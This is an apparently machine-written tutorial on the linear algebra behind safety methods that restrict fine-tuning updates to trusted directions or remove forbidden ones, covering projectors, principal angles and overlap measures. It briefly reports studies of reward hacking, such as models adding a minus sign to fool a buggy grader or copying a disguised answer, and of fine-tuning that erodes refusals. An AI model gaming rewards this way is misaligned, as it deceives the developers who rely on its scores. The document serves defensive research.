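# When restricting training updates to trusted directions equals removing forbidden ones

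## What does it mean to restrict an update to trusted directions, or to remove forbidden ones?

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Training that improves a model at one task can make it worse at another. For example, a chat model that has just learned from harmless examples may stop refusing dangerous requests. Some safety methods treat the update, meaning the change in the weights, as an arrow in a space of very many dimensions and correct where it points. Some of these methods keep only the part of the arrow that lies along directions researchers trust. Others remove only the part that lies along directions researchers believe are harmful. The two rules often give different results, even though they sound similar, and a little linear algebra is enough to show why.

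### How training changes a model

We can write all the weights of a model as one long list, w = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ). For the largest version of GPT-3, the list has 175 billion entries. A loss function measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient is a second list of the same length, and each entry is how fast the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

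Suppose a toy model has two weights and the loss (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)². At w = (1, 2), the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−4, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the update is (0.4, −0.2), which changes the weights to (1.4, 1.8) and lowers the loss to 3.2. The update is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It starts from the weights Φ₀ and, after many gradient steps, ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, in the notation of *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). "Update" can mean a single step or the total change ΔΦ. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model produces its own answers and training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

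Most of a model's weights are in matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes an original matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and trains an update BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For example, with r = 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), then BA has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2), both multiples of A. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million numbers to train, while a rank-one update has 24,576.

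Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even at that size. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA also performs about as well as full updates in reinforcement learning, even at minimal rank. Useful learning can therefore fit into very few directions, which makes it at least plausible to confine an update to a few good ones. But LoRA limits only the number of directions, so the ones learned in training can still be bad.

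### Two ways that training goes wrong

Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can unintentionally undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

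Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but starts to lay out a plan after 200 steps of rank-16 LoRA on Alpaca. It still refuses after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

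Cao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side, and further in the versions that complied more. Qi and colleagues had suggested forgetting as a possible cause of the damage, and this result counts against the simplest form of that idea. Drift along a readable direction is also the kind of change a geometric method might prevent. But the probe reads activations, so it does not identify which weight changes caused the drift.

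Reward hacking is a different kind of failure. The reward in reinforcement learning is a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can increase it through a shortcut without doing the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted a bug in a mathematics grader so that it accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. Models trained with this grader learned to reason as usual and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. In another version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and a model learned to copy it.

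Training strengthens a shortcut that scores well, as Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Recent agents often take such shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three data-modelling tasks, each with an optional shortcut, and 57.1% of the runs ended in reward hacking. A written rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. If instructions have so little effect, there is some reason to change the training update instead.

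### Subspaces, projectors and the singular value decomposition

An update with n entries is a vector in n-dimensional space, and two or three dimensions are enough for the examples.

A **subspace** is a set of vectors that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each. The vectors (a, b, 0) form a subspace of three-dimensional space, which is a plane through the origin. The vectors (1, b, 0) do not form a subspace, because doubling one of them gives a first entry of 2. The **dimension** of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it, so a plane has dimension two and a line has dimension one.

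An **orthonormal basis** is a set of mutually perpendicular vectors of length one whose combinations fill the subspace. For the sheet, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form one. When the available vectors are not perpendicular, the Gram–Schmidt method makes them so. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, 2019) gives an example that starts with (2, 0) and (1, 1). The part of (1, 1) that lies along (2, 0) is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). Shrinking (2, 0) to length one gives (1, 0), which completes the basis.

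The **orthogonal complement** of a subspace consists of all vectors perpendicular to everything in it. *Orthogonal Complements and Decompositions*, from Coordinated Linear Algebra, uses the example of the horizontal plane, whose complement is the vertical line of vectors (0, 0, c). Every vector splits in exactly one way into a part in the subspace and a part in the complement. The online course text Ximera gives a short proof of this uniqueness. If there were two candidates for the part in the subspace, their difference would lie in both the subspace and its complement. It would then be perpendicular to itself, which is true only of the zero vector.

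A **projector** is the matrix P that sends each vector to its nearest point in a subspace. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, then P = UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is the transpose of U. For the line through (1, 1), U is the single column (1/√2, 1/√2), and both rows of P are (½, ½). This P sends (3, 1) to (2, 2) and sends (2, 2) to itself, so applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once. The remainder, (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), is perpendicular to the line, so the squared lengths add up, 10 = 8 + 2. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity matrix, sends (3, 1) to this remainder and is the projector onto the orthogonal complement.

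Researchers rarely know the relevant directions in advance and have to extract them from data, usually with the **singular value decomposition** (SVD). The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ. The output-side vectors u have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the input-side vectors v. The singular values σ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has two pieces. The larger has σ = 2√2, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, and supplies the row (2, 2). The smaller has σ = √2, u = (0, 1) and v = (1, −1)/√2, and supplies the row (1, −1). The squared entries of the matrix sum to 10, and the larger piece accounts for 8 of that, so the best one-dimensional summary of the output side is the direction (1, 0).

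*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies the SVD to the alignment delta, the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of its base model, and keeps the leading directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the SVD to the weight change from a short training run on clean data.

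### The two rules on one update

The **trusted subspace** T is the set of directions along which an update may move the model. The **forbidden subspace** F is the set of directions that a method removes from an update because researchers think they cause harm. P_T and P_F are the projectors onto T and F, and x is the update.

- **Restriction** replaces x by P_T x.
- **Removal** replaces x by x − P_F x, which is the same as (I − P_F)x.

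T could be the leading directions of a clean training run. Deng and colleagues use these, but they also weight each direction by its singular value, so with several directions their map is no longer an exact projector. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides an example of F for models that answer questions about videos. There, F is an estimate of the directions through which fine-tuning teaches a model to answer from the text alone.

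Now let T be the first axis of three-dimensional space, F the second axis, and x = (3, 2, 6).

| Axis | Status | Original update | After restriction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | trusted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | forbidden | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | unclassified | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both rules keep the 3 and delete the 2. The 6 lies along the third axis, which is **unclassified**, meaning it is perpendicular to both T and F. Restriction deletes the unclassified part of an update, while removal keeps it.

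In a real model, the unclassified part can be very large. Suppose that a matrix has 12,288 output dimensions and that T and F are perpendicular and have ten dimensions each. Then 12,268 dimensions are unclassified. An update in a random direction would on average keep less than 0.1% of its squared length under restriction and more than 99.9% under removal. Real updates are not random, so these figures are an extreme case, but they illustrate how much the result can depend on directions that nobody has examined.

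Which rule is safer depends on what the unclassified directions contain. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* estimates the shortcut subspace and acknowledges that the update can still follow any part of the shortcut outside that estimate. Restricting the update to T would prevent that, but it would also block any useful skill the model could learn only by moving outside T.

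Both rules act on the update and leave the existing weights alone. If the toy model starts at (1, 5, 1), removal takes it to (4, 5, 7), with the second weight staying at 5 rather than dropping to zero. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that the original model may use a suspect direction for legitimate purposes, so the method should only stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it. The drawback is that a fault already in the original model remains.

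### Forbidden and protected directions

Some methods delete directions from an update for nearly the opposite reason, which is that existing safe behaviour depends on them. These directions form a **protected subspace**. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a low-dimensional subspace of a model's activations that mediates refusal. Fine-tuning that shifts activations along those directions may disrupt refusals, and one way to prevent this is to delete the same directions from the output side of each weight update. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) protects a model's general abilities in a similar way. It takes the leading singular directions of the original weight matrix, on both the input and output sides, and removes every part of the update that involves either set.

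Protecting a direction uses the same formula as forbidding one, x − Px, but requires different evidence. To forbid a direction, researchers need grounds to think that moving along it causes harm. To protect one, they need grounds to think that the model's good behaviour depends on it and that movement along it would disturb that behaviour. A direction produced by safety training could be trusted or protected, depending on whether further movement along it would strengthen the model's refusals or disrupt them. In some experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a fine-tuning update inside a subspace; in others, they kept only the part outside the same subspace.

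Forbidden and protected directions can also overlap. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) targets backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. It edits a trained model's weights to delete the direction associated with the trigger. Part of that direction may lie in the model's refusal subspace, so the method deletes only the part perpendicular to that subspace. If the backdoor direction were (0.6, 0.8) and refusal ran along the first axis, the edit would act along (0, 0.8) and leave the first axis unchanged.

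P_T x and (I − P_F)x are equal for every possible update x only if F is the orthogonal complement of T, which leaves no direction unclassified. Two subspaces of a few dimensions each cannot meet that condition in a space of thousands of dimensions. For them, what matters in practice is how much the two results differ on the updates that training actually produces, and whether the difference is useful learning or harm that nobody has yet identified.

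## How is the overlap between two subspaces measured?

How much restriction and removal differ depends partly on the relative position of the trusted subspace T and the forbidden subspace F. For two lines through the origin, a single angle describes this completely. Higher-dimensional subspaces can be close along one direction and far apart along another, so describing their relative position takes several angles.

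### Principal angles

**Principal angles** are a list of angles between two subspaces, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The idea goes back to 1875 and Jordan's *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. The modern definition, as Björck and Golub (1973) give it in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, builds the list one angle at a time:

1. Choose a vector u₁ in T and a vector v₁ in F, both of length one, so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This angle is θ₁.
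2. Keep only the vectors in T that are perpendicular to u₁ and the vectors in F that are perpendicular to v₁. The smallest angle between these is θ₂.
3. Continue in the same way until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length one is their inner product uᵀv, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each step therefore finds a u and v with the largest possible uᵀv. The angles run from smallest to largest and lie between 0 and 90 degrees. Several pairs of u and v may give the same largest value at a step, but Björck and Golub note that the angles are the same whichever pair is chosen.

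For example, a floor and a wall, extended to full planes through the origin, meet in a line, so θ₁ is 0. Each plane has one remaining direction perpendicular to that line. These two directions are perpendicular to each other, so θ₂ is 90 degrees.

T and F have good **separation** if all their principal angles are close to 90 degrees.

### Computing the angles

The principal angles between T and F can be computed without searching over all possible vectors. Let T have k dimensions and F have m, in a space of n dimensions. Let the columns of Q_T form an orthonormal basis of T, and the columns of Q_F an orthonormal basis of F. Then M = Q_TᵀQ_F is a k × m matrix whose entries are the inner products of the basis vectors of T with those of F. Björck and Golub prove that the singular values of M are the cosines of the principal angles.

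Every unit vector in T has the form Q_T y, and every unit vector in F has the form Q_F z, where y and z are also unit vectors. Their inner product is yᵀMz, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of M. Searching again among the y and z perpendicular to the first y and z, respectively, gives the second singular value, and so on. This is the same procedure as in the definition.

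For example, let T be the plane of the first two axes in four-dimensional space, and let F have the orthonormal basis (0.48, 0.64, 0.6, 0) and (−0.48, 0.36, 0, 0.8). Then M consists of the first two entries of each basis vector of F:

| | First basis vector of F | Second basis vector of F |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| Second axis | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The two columns of M are perpendicular, so their lengths, 0.8 and 0.6, are the singular values. These are the cosines of the principal angles, which are 36.9 and 53.1 degrees. The vector in T closest to F is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which lies along neither axis.

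Cosines are a poor way to find very small angles, because the cosine hardly changes near zero. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2. At θ = 10⁻⁸ the difference from 1 is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so double-precision arithmetic rounds the cosine to 1. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that the computed cosines of angles below 10⁻⁸ were typically all equal. Coarser number formats have this problem at much larger angles. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the cosine of any angle below about 3.6 degrees rounds to 1.

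The sine of a small angle is close to the angle itself, so computing the angle from its sine avoids this problem. Björck and Golub get the sines from the singular values of (I − P_T)Q_F, the matrix containing the part of each basis vector of F that lies outside T. This works as long as F has no more dimensions than T. In the example, the parts outside T are (0, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.8), so the sines are 0.6 and 0.8. Björck and Golub tested both methods on two 13-dimensional subspaces that share exactly one direction, using a computer with about eight digits of precision. The smallest angle should have been zero, but the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to 0.024 degrees. The computed sine was 0.00000000.

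Sines, by contrast, are inaccurate near 90 degrees. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) therefore combines the two methods, and the Python library SciPy uses its formula. SciPy's function lists the angles from largest to smallest, so the first is θ for the least aligned directions. If T and F are almost perpendicular, cosines alone are accurate enough. Small angles matter more when researchers compare two estimates of the same subspace, or compare T with the orthogonal complement of F.

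### Reducing the angles to one number

A language model has hundreds of weight matrices, and each can have its own list of angles. Researchers usually report one number per matrix, or an average over matrices, but they do not all use the same measure.

One option is to report the smallest or largest angle between the subspaces. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes the smallest angle as the closest alignment and the largest as the worst-case misalignment. The largest angle is the worst case for subspaces that should agree, but T and F should be far apart, so their worst case is the smallest angle. If it is zero, at least one direction is both trusted and forbidden.

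The most common summary is the mean squared cosine. The squared entries of M have the same sum as its squared singular values, so this number does not even require an SVD. With ‖M‖_F² for the sum of the squared entries, the formula is

‖M‖_F² / min(k, m).

Ponkshe and colleagues call this the **mode subspace overlap**. Hu and colleagues had already used the same formula in the LoRA paper, where they called it a "normalized subspace similarity". *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) calls it the "subspace alignment score". In the example, the overlap is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5.

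The mode subspace overlap is the average share of a random direction's squared length that remains when it is projected from the smaller subspace onto the larger one. An overlap of 1 therefore means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger, but the two are identical only if they have the same dimension. For example, a single forbidden direction inside a 100-dimensional trusted subspace gives an overlap of 1, although the other 99 trusted dimensions are perpendicular to it.

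Deng and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them, which gives the **mean canonical correlation**, named after the statistical method in which the same cosines appear. When each subspace has only one direction, this is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example it is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. It is never smaller than the mode subspace overlap, and it can be far larger for weakly aligned subspaces. If every cosine is 0.1, the mean canonical correlation is 0.1 and the mode subspace overlap is 0.01. Comparing figures from different papers is therefore risky without checking which formula each used.

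Some papers give a distance instead. *Majorization for Changes in Angles Between Subspaces* describes the chordal distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. If the dimensions of the subspaces are known, the chordal distance and the mode subspace overlap can each be calculated from the other, because each squared sine is 1 minus the squared cosine.

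### What a single number can hide

Let T again be the plane of the first two axes in four-dimensional space, with two other choices of F for comparison. The first is the plane of the first and third axes, which shares a line with T. The second has the basis (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, and every direction in it is 45 degrees from T.

| Measure | Earlier example | Shared line | All at 45 degrees |
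|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 36.9° | 0° | 45° |
| Largest angle | 53.1° | 90° | 45° |
| Mode subspace overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The mode subspace overlap is the same for all three pairs, but the pairs would behave very differently in training. If T and F share the first axis, restriction keeps all of an update along that axis, while removal deletes it. If every direction in T is at 45 degrees to F, removal takes away only half of the squared length of an update in T. The mean canonical correlation distinguishes the pairs, but it is lowest for the only pair with a direction that is both fully trusted and fully forbidden. The smallest angle is zero for that pair, but it would also be zero if T and F were identical.

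For a safety method, the full list of angles is worth reporting, or at least the smallest angle and the mode subspace overlap.

These numbers compare subspaces. To describe a particular update, researchers use the share of its squared length, often called its energy, that lies inside a subspace. For an update matrix X, the energy share in T is ‖P_T X‖_F² / ‖X‖_F², which Ponkshe and colleagues call the energy-kept ratio. The update (3, 2, 6) from the previous section has a squared length of 49. With the first axis trusted and the second forbidden, its energy share is 9/49, or 18%, in T and 4/49, or 8%, in F. T and F are perpendicular, so their mode subspace overlap is zero, yet 73% of the update's energy lies outside both. The **coverage** of an update is the share of its energy in the span of T and F together, here 27%. The two shares add up to the coverage because T and F are perpendicular.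 If T and F overlap, the sum can count the same energy twice.

Any subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, so restricting an update to T does not change it if it moves backwards along a trusted direction. For this reason, *Mostly Reading* (2026), which compares LoRA updates trained on different documents, reports two statistics. Subspace overlap measures whether two updates use the same directions, and the cosine between the whole updates measures whether they point the same way. An update BA and its opposite −BA have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1.

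### Measures that depend on the basis

A subspace has many orthonormal bases, and a measure of overlap should not depend on which one a researcher chooses. The singular values of M do not depend on this choice, because changing the basis of T or F only rotates or reflects the rows or columns of M.

Comparing matrices entry by entry is less safe. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that a LoRA update BA equals (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix R. Two training runs can therefore produce the same update with very different B and A, and the cosine similarity between the two B matrices' entries would then be misleading.

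The largest entry of M has a similar problem. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* to compare safety training with a model's existing weights. They took the leading eight input-side singular vectors of the safety update and of the original weight matrix, multiplied the two bases, and reported the largest entry of the product. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA safety training and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They concluded that LoRA builds a nearly orthogonal safety subspace.

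But the largest entry of M can be well below the largest cosine, though never above it. Each entry is the inner product of just one pair of basis vectors, and a combination of basis vectors can be much closer to the other subspace than any single basis vector is. In the four-dimensional example, the largest entry is 0.64 and the largest cosine is 0.8. If T had the basis (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) instead, M would have 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The largest entry would then be 0.8, although neither subspace would have changed.

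With eight directions on each side, the largest entry of M can be eight times smaller than the largest singular value. If all 64 entries are 0.1, the vector in T with coordinate 1/√8 along each of T's eight basis vectors and the matching vector in F have an inner product of 64 × 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. No larger value is possible when the largest entry is 0.1, because the largest singular value is at most the square root of the sum of squared entries, √(64 × 0.01) = 0.8. The smallest angle can therefore be anywhere from 37 to 84 degrees.

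The largest cosine would reach the upper limit of 0.8 only if the entries lined up perfectly. If the entries were random noise, a largest entry of 0.1 would go with a largest cosine of about 0.2, so the LoRA subspaces in Mou and colleagues' experiment may well be close to perpendicular. The singular values of the same matrices would show whether they are. Their figure for full fine-tuning is more conclusive, since an entry above 0.4 guarantees a largest cosine above 0.4.

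### Choosing how many directions to compare

Every measure so far also depends on the number of directions in each subspace. To set this number, Ponkshe and colleagues keep the fewest leading singular vectors that account for a given fraction of the energy, the sum of squared singular values. Hu and colleagues instead calculate the overlap for many pairs of subspace sizes, which shows whether the strongest directions overlap even if the weaker ones do not.

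Comparing too many directions can create meaningless overlap. An update of rank 4 has only four singular vectors with nonzero singular values. If a program computes eight, the other four are arbitrary directions along which the update does not act. Mou and colleagues saw this in their similarity measure, which was close to zero when the number of singular vectors did not exceed the LoRA rank and rose substantially when it did. In 1973, Björck and Golub warned of a related difficulty, which is that a tiny error in a matrix can change its rank. They proposed discarding singular values below a chosen tolerance before computing any angles.

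### How much overlap would chance produce?

Even unrelated subspaces overlap a little, so an overlap needs a baseline.

A random unit vector in n dimensions has n entries whose squares sum to 1. No axis is special, so each square is 1/n on average. If we rotate the axes so that the first k span T, the vector's energy share in T is the sum of its first k squared entries, which is k/n on average.

Now let F be a random m-dimensional subspace. Each of its m basis vectors is a random unit vector, with an average energy share of k/n in T. These shares sum to ‖M‖_F², so its average is km/n. This holds even though the basis vectors are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Dividing by the smaller of k and m gives the expected mode subspace overlap, max(k, m)/n, which Ponkshe and colleagues use as their baseline.

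Two random subspaces of dimension 4 in a space of 5,120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this value as the baseline for activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Subspaces that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one had an average overlap of 0.513 across four subject areas, 657 times the baseline. The baseline is much higher for large subspaces. If each had 2,560 dimensions, two random subspaces would have an expected overlap of 0.5, close to the 0.513 found in the paper, even though they are unrelated. Subspaces of dimensions k and m in an n-dimensional space must share at least k + m − n dimensions if k + m is greater than n.

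An overlap can be far above chance and still be very small. For random 4-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation of the overlap is only about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.002 would be more than four standard deviations above the baseline, strong evidence that the subspaces are not random with respect to each other. But the typical cosine would be √0.002, or 0.045, an angle of 87 degrees. A vector in one subspace would have, on average, 0.2% of its energy in the other. Nadaf found a less extreme case when comparing an 8-dimensional persona subspace with one for writing style. The overlap was 0.182 against a baseline of 0.0016, more than a hundred times chance, yet about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

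The ratio of the overlap to its chance level helps show whether two subspaces are related at all, but the cosines themselves are more useful for predicting how restriction and removal will differ.

The average can also be low when two subspaces overlap completely in one direction. Suppose T and F have 100 dimensions each in the same 5,120-dimensional space, share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular. Their mode subspace overlap is 1/100, about half the chance baseline of 0.0195, but an update along the shared direction would be both fully trusted and fully forbidden.

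The formula max(k, m)/n assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is rarely true of trained models or of the calculations researchers apply to them. Nadaf also compared how three fine-tuned models had shifted the same activations, after subtracting a component common to all three. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. But subtracting a common component makes the remainders related, even if the models have nothing else in common. Nadaf therefore ran the same calculation on matched random adapters and got a baseline of 0.11, about eight times as high.

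LoRA can also shift the reference level. *Mostly Reading* considers two LoRA adapters of rank r that receive the same gradient G and whose A matrices stay close to their independent random starting values. To a first approximation, each update is proportional to GAᵀA, so each adapter keeps only the part of G that lies in its own r random input directions. If the weight matrix has d input dimensions, the cosine between the two updates is near r/d, which is 0.004 for r = 16 and d = 4,096. If G has rank r or less, the two updates still have the same output directions, so their mode subspace overlap on the output side is 1.

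## When do the two operations give the same result?

Restriction turns an update x into P_T x, and removal turns it into x − P_F x. The **discrepancy** is the restricted update minus the update after removal:

P_T x − (x − P_F x) = (P_T + P_F − I)x.

The results of the two rules on x differ by Dx, where the matrix D = P_T + P_F − I depends only on the two subspaces. The rules agree on x if Dx is zero. Otherwise, the length of Dx is the distance between their results.

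### Agreement on every update

Restriction and removal agree on every update exactly when T is the orthogonal complement of F.

To prove this, first suppose that T is the complement of F. The projector onto this complement is I − P_F, so P_T = I − P_F and D is zero. Conversely, suppose that P_T x = x − P_F x for every x. Over all x, the values of P_T x make up T, and the values of x − P_F x make up the complement of F. These values are the same, so T is the complement of F.

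If T has k dimensions and F has m, the complement of F has n − m. The two operations can therefore agree on every update only if k + m = n.

If k + m ≠ n, the two rules disagree completely on at least one update of length 1. When k + m is less than n, T and F together cannot span the space, so some x of length 1 is perpendicular to both. Restriction turns this x into zero, and removal leaves it unchanged. When k + m is greater than n, T and F share a direction. Restriction leaves an x of length 1 along that direction unchanged, and removal turns it into zero. Knyazev, Jujunashvili and Argentati (2007), in *Angles Between Infinite Dimensional Subspaces*, discuss a related fact: if, for some constant c < 1, the results of two projectors differ by at most c times the vector's length for every vector, their subspaces have the same dimension. Here the two projectors are P_T and I − P_F.

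The two operations can give different results even when the dimensions of T and F add up to the dimension of the whole space. In the four-dimensional example from the previous section, T is the plane of the first two axes and F is a plane at angles of 36.9 and 53.1 degrees to it, so their dimensions add up to four. But restricting the update (0, 0, 1, 0) to T gives zero, while removing its F component gives (−0.288, −0.384, 0.64, 0), which has length 0.8.

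The theorem implies that every restriction is also a removal, usually with a very large forbidden subspace. Restricting updates to ten trusted directions in a 4,096-dimensional space is the same as forbidding the other 4,086 dimensions. Likewise, removing ten forbidden directions is the same as trusting the other 4,086 dimensions, nearly all of which nobody has examined.

Some methods choose their subspaces so that the two operations give the same result. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects the directions on which a model's general abilities depend and restricts safety updates to their orthogonal complement. A lemma in the paper shows that the steepest allowed descent is opposite to the gradient's projection onto this complement. The rest of the gradient lies in the protected subspace and doesn't affect the slope of the loss along any allowed direction. Keeping the projection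 is therefore the same as removing the protected part.

The method of Deng and colleagues fits the theorem only if there is a single trusted direction. With five or ten, it multiplies the part of the gradient along each direction by that direction's share of the sum of the singular values. If there were two trusted directions with equal singular values, it would halve the gradient along each. No choice of F makes removal do this, because removing twice gives the same result as removing once, while halving twice leaves a quarter.

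When T and F are the same subspace, restricting an update to T and removing F from it give two results that add up to the original update, as in the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues. The difference between the two results is always as long as the update. For example, if T and F are both the first axis and x = (3, 4), restriction gives (3, 0) and removal gives (0, 4). Their difference, (3, −4), has the same length as x.

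### Reducing the problem to planes

Most pairs of subspaces are neither complementary nor identical. Böttcher and Spitkovsky (2017), in *Robert Sheckley's Answerer for two orthogonal projections*, recall that the mathematician Glazman liked to ask what an infinite-dimensional construction would look like in two dimensions. Two projectors can be understood almost entirely from the two-dimensional case.

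The result behind this is a theorem that Halmos (1969) published in *Two subspaces*. Dixmier, Davis and others had worked on the same structure earlier, but Simon (2017), in *Unitaries Permuting Two Orthogonal Projections*, credits Halmos with the clearest version. In a finite-dimensional space, the theorem splits the space into mutually perpendicular pieces, and each projector maps every piece into itself. Four of the pieces, any of which may be empty apart from the zero vector, are:

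- the directions that T and F share
- the directions in T that are perpendicular to F
- the directions in F that are perpendicular to T
- the unclassified directions, which are perpendicular to both

The rest of the space consists of planes, one for each principal angle θ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. Each plane contains one line from T and one line from F, and the two lines meet at angle θ.

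*On Kahn's flow conjecture* (Keevash, 2026), a combinatorics paper, gives a short proof for finite dimensions. The proof constructs a plane, which we can compute in the four-dimensional example. The vector in T closest to F is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which makes an angle θ with F, where cos θ = 0.8. Its projection onto F is (0.384, 0.512, 0.48, 0). Projecting this back onto T gives cos²θ u = 0.64u. Subtracting 0.64u from the projection onto F leaves (0, 0, 0.48, 0), which is perpendicular to T and has length cos θ sin θ. Dividing by that length gives v = (0, 0, 1, 0), and u and v span the plane.

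The same steps work for any principal angle between 0 and 90 degrees. They give P_F u = cos²θ u + cos θ sin θ v, and applying P_F again gives P_F v = cos θ sin θ u + sin²θ v. Both results lie in the plane of u and v, so P_F keeps vectors from that plane within it. P_T does too, since it leaves u unchanged and maps v to zero. In the example, the other plane contains (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and the fourth axis.

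### The eigenvalues of the discrepancy matrix

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks, flips or turns into zero, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it. In the coordinates u and v, the three matrices for one plane have these rows:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| P_T | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| P_F | cos²θ, cos θ sin θ | cos θ sin θ, sin²θ |
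| D = P_T + P_F − I | cos²θ, cos θ sin θ | cos θ sin θ, −cos²θ |

D is cos θ times the matrix with rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, −cos θ), which reflects the plane across the line halfway between T and F. Reflections preserve length, so D multiplies the length of every vector in the plane by cos θ.

The reflection leaves a vector on the halfway line unchanged and flips a vector perpendicular to it, so their eigenvalues under D are +cos θ and −cos θ. Restriction keeps more of a vector than removal does when its eigenvalue is positive, and less when it is negative.

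In the other four pieces, each rule either keeps a vector whole or deletes it:

| Part of the space | Restriction | Removal | Eigenvalue of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by T and F | keeps | deletes | +1 |
| In T, perpendicular to F | keeps | keeps | 0 |
| In F, perpendicular to T | deletes | deletes | 0 |
| Unclassified | deletes | keeps | −1 |
| Plane with angle θ | keeps the part in T | keeps the part perpendicular to F | +cos θ and −cos θ |

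Knyazev and colleagues state an equivalent result for the sum P_T + P_F, whose eigenvalues, apart from 0 and 1, are 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. Subtracting the identity matrix turns these into cos θ and −cos θ.

Every eigenvalue of D lies between −1 and +1 inclusive, so the discrepancy is never longer than the update. The full-unit disagreement that arises when the dimensions do not add up is therefore the largest possible.

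The eigenvalues also determine how many directions remain unclassified. The diagonal entries of a projector add up to the dimension of its subspace, so those of D add up to k + m − n. For a symmetric matrix like D, this is also the sum of the eigenvalues. The pairs +cos θ and −cos θ cancel, which leaves

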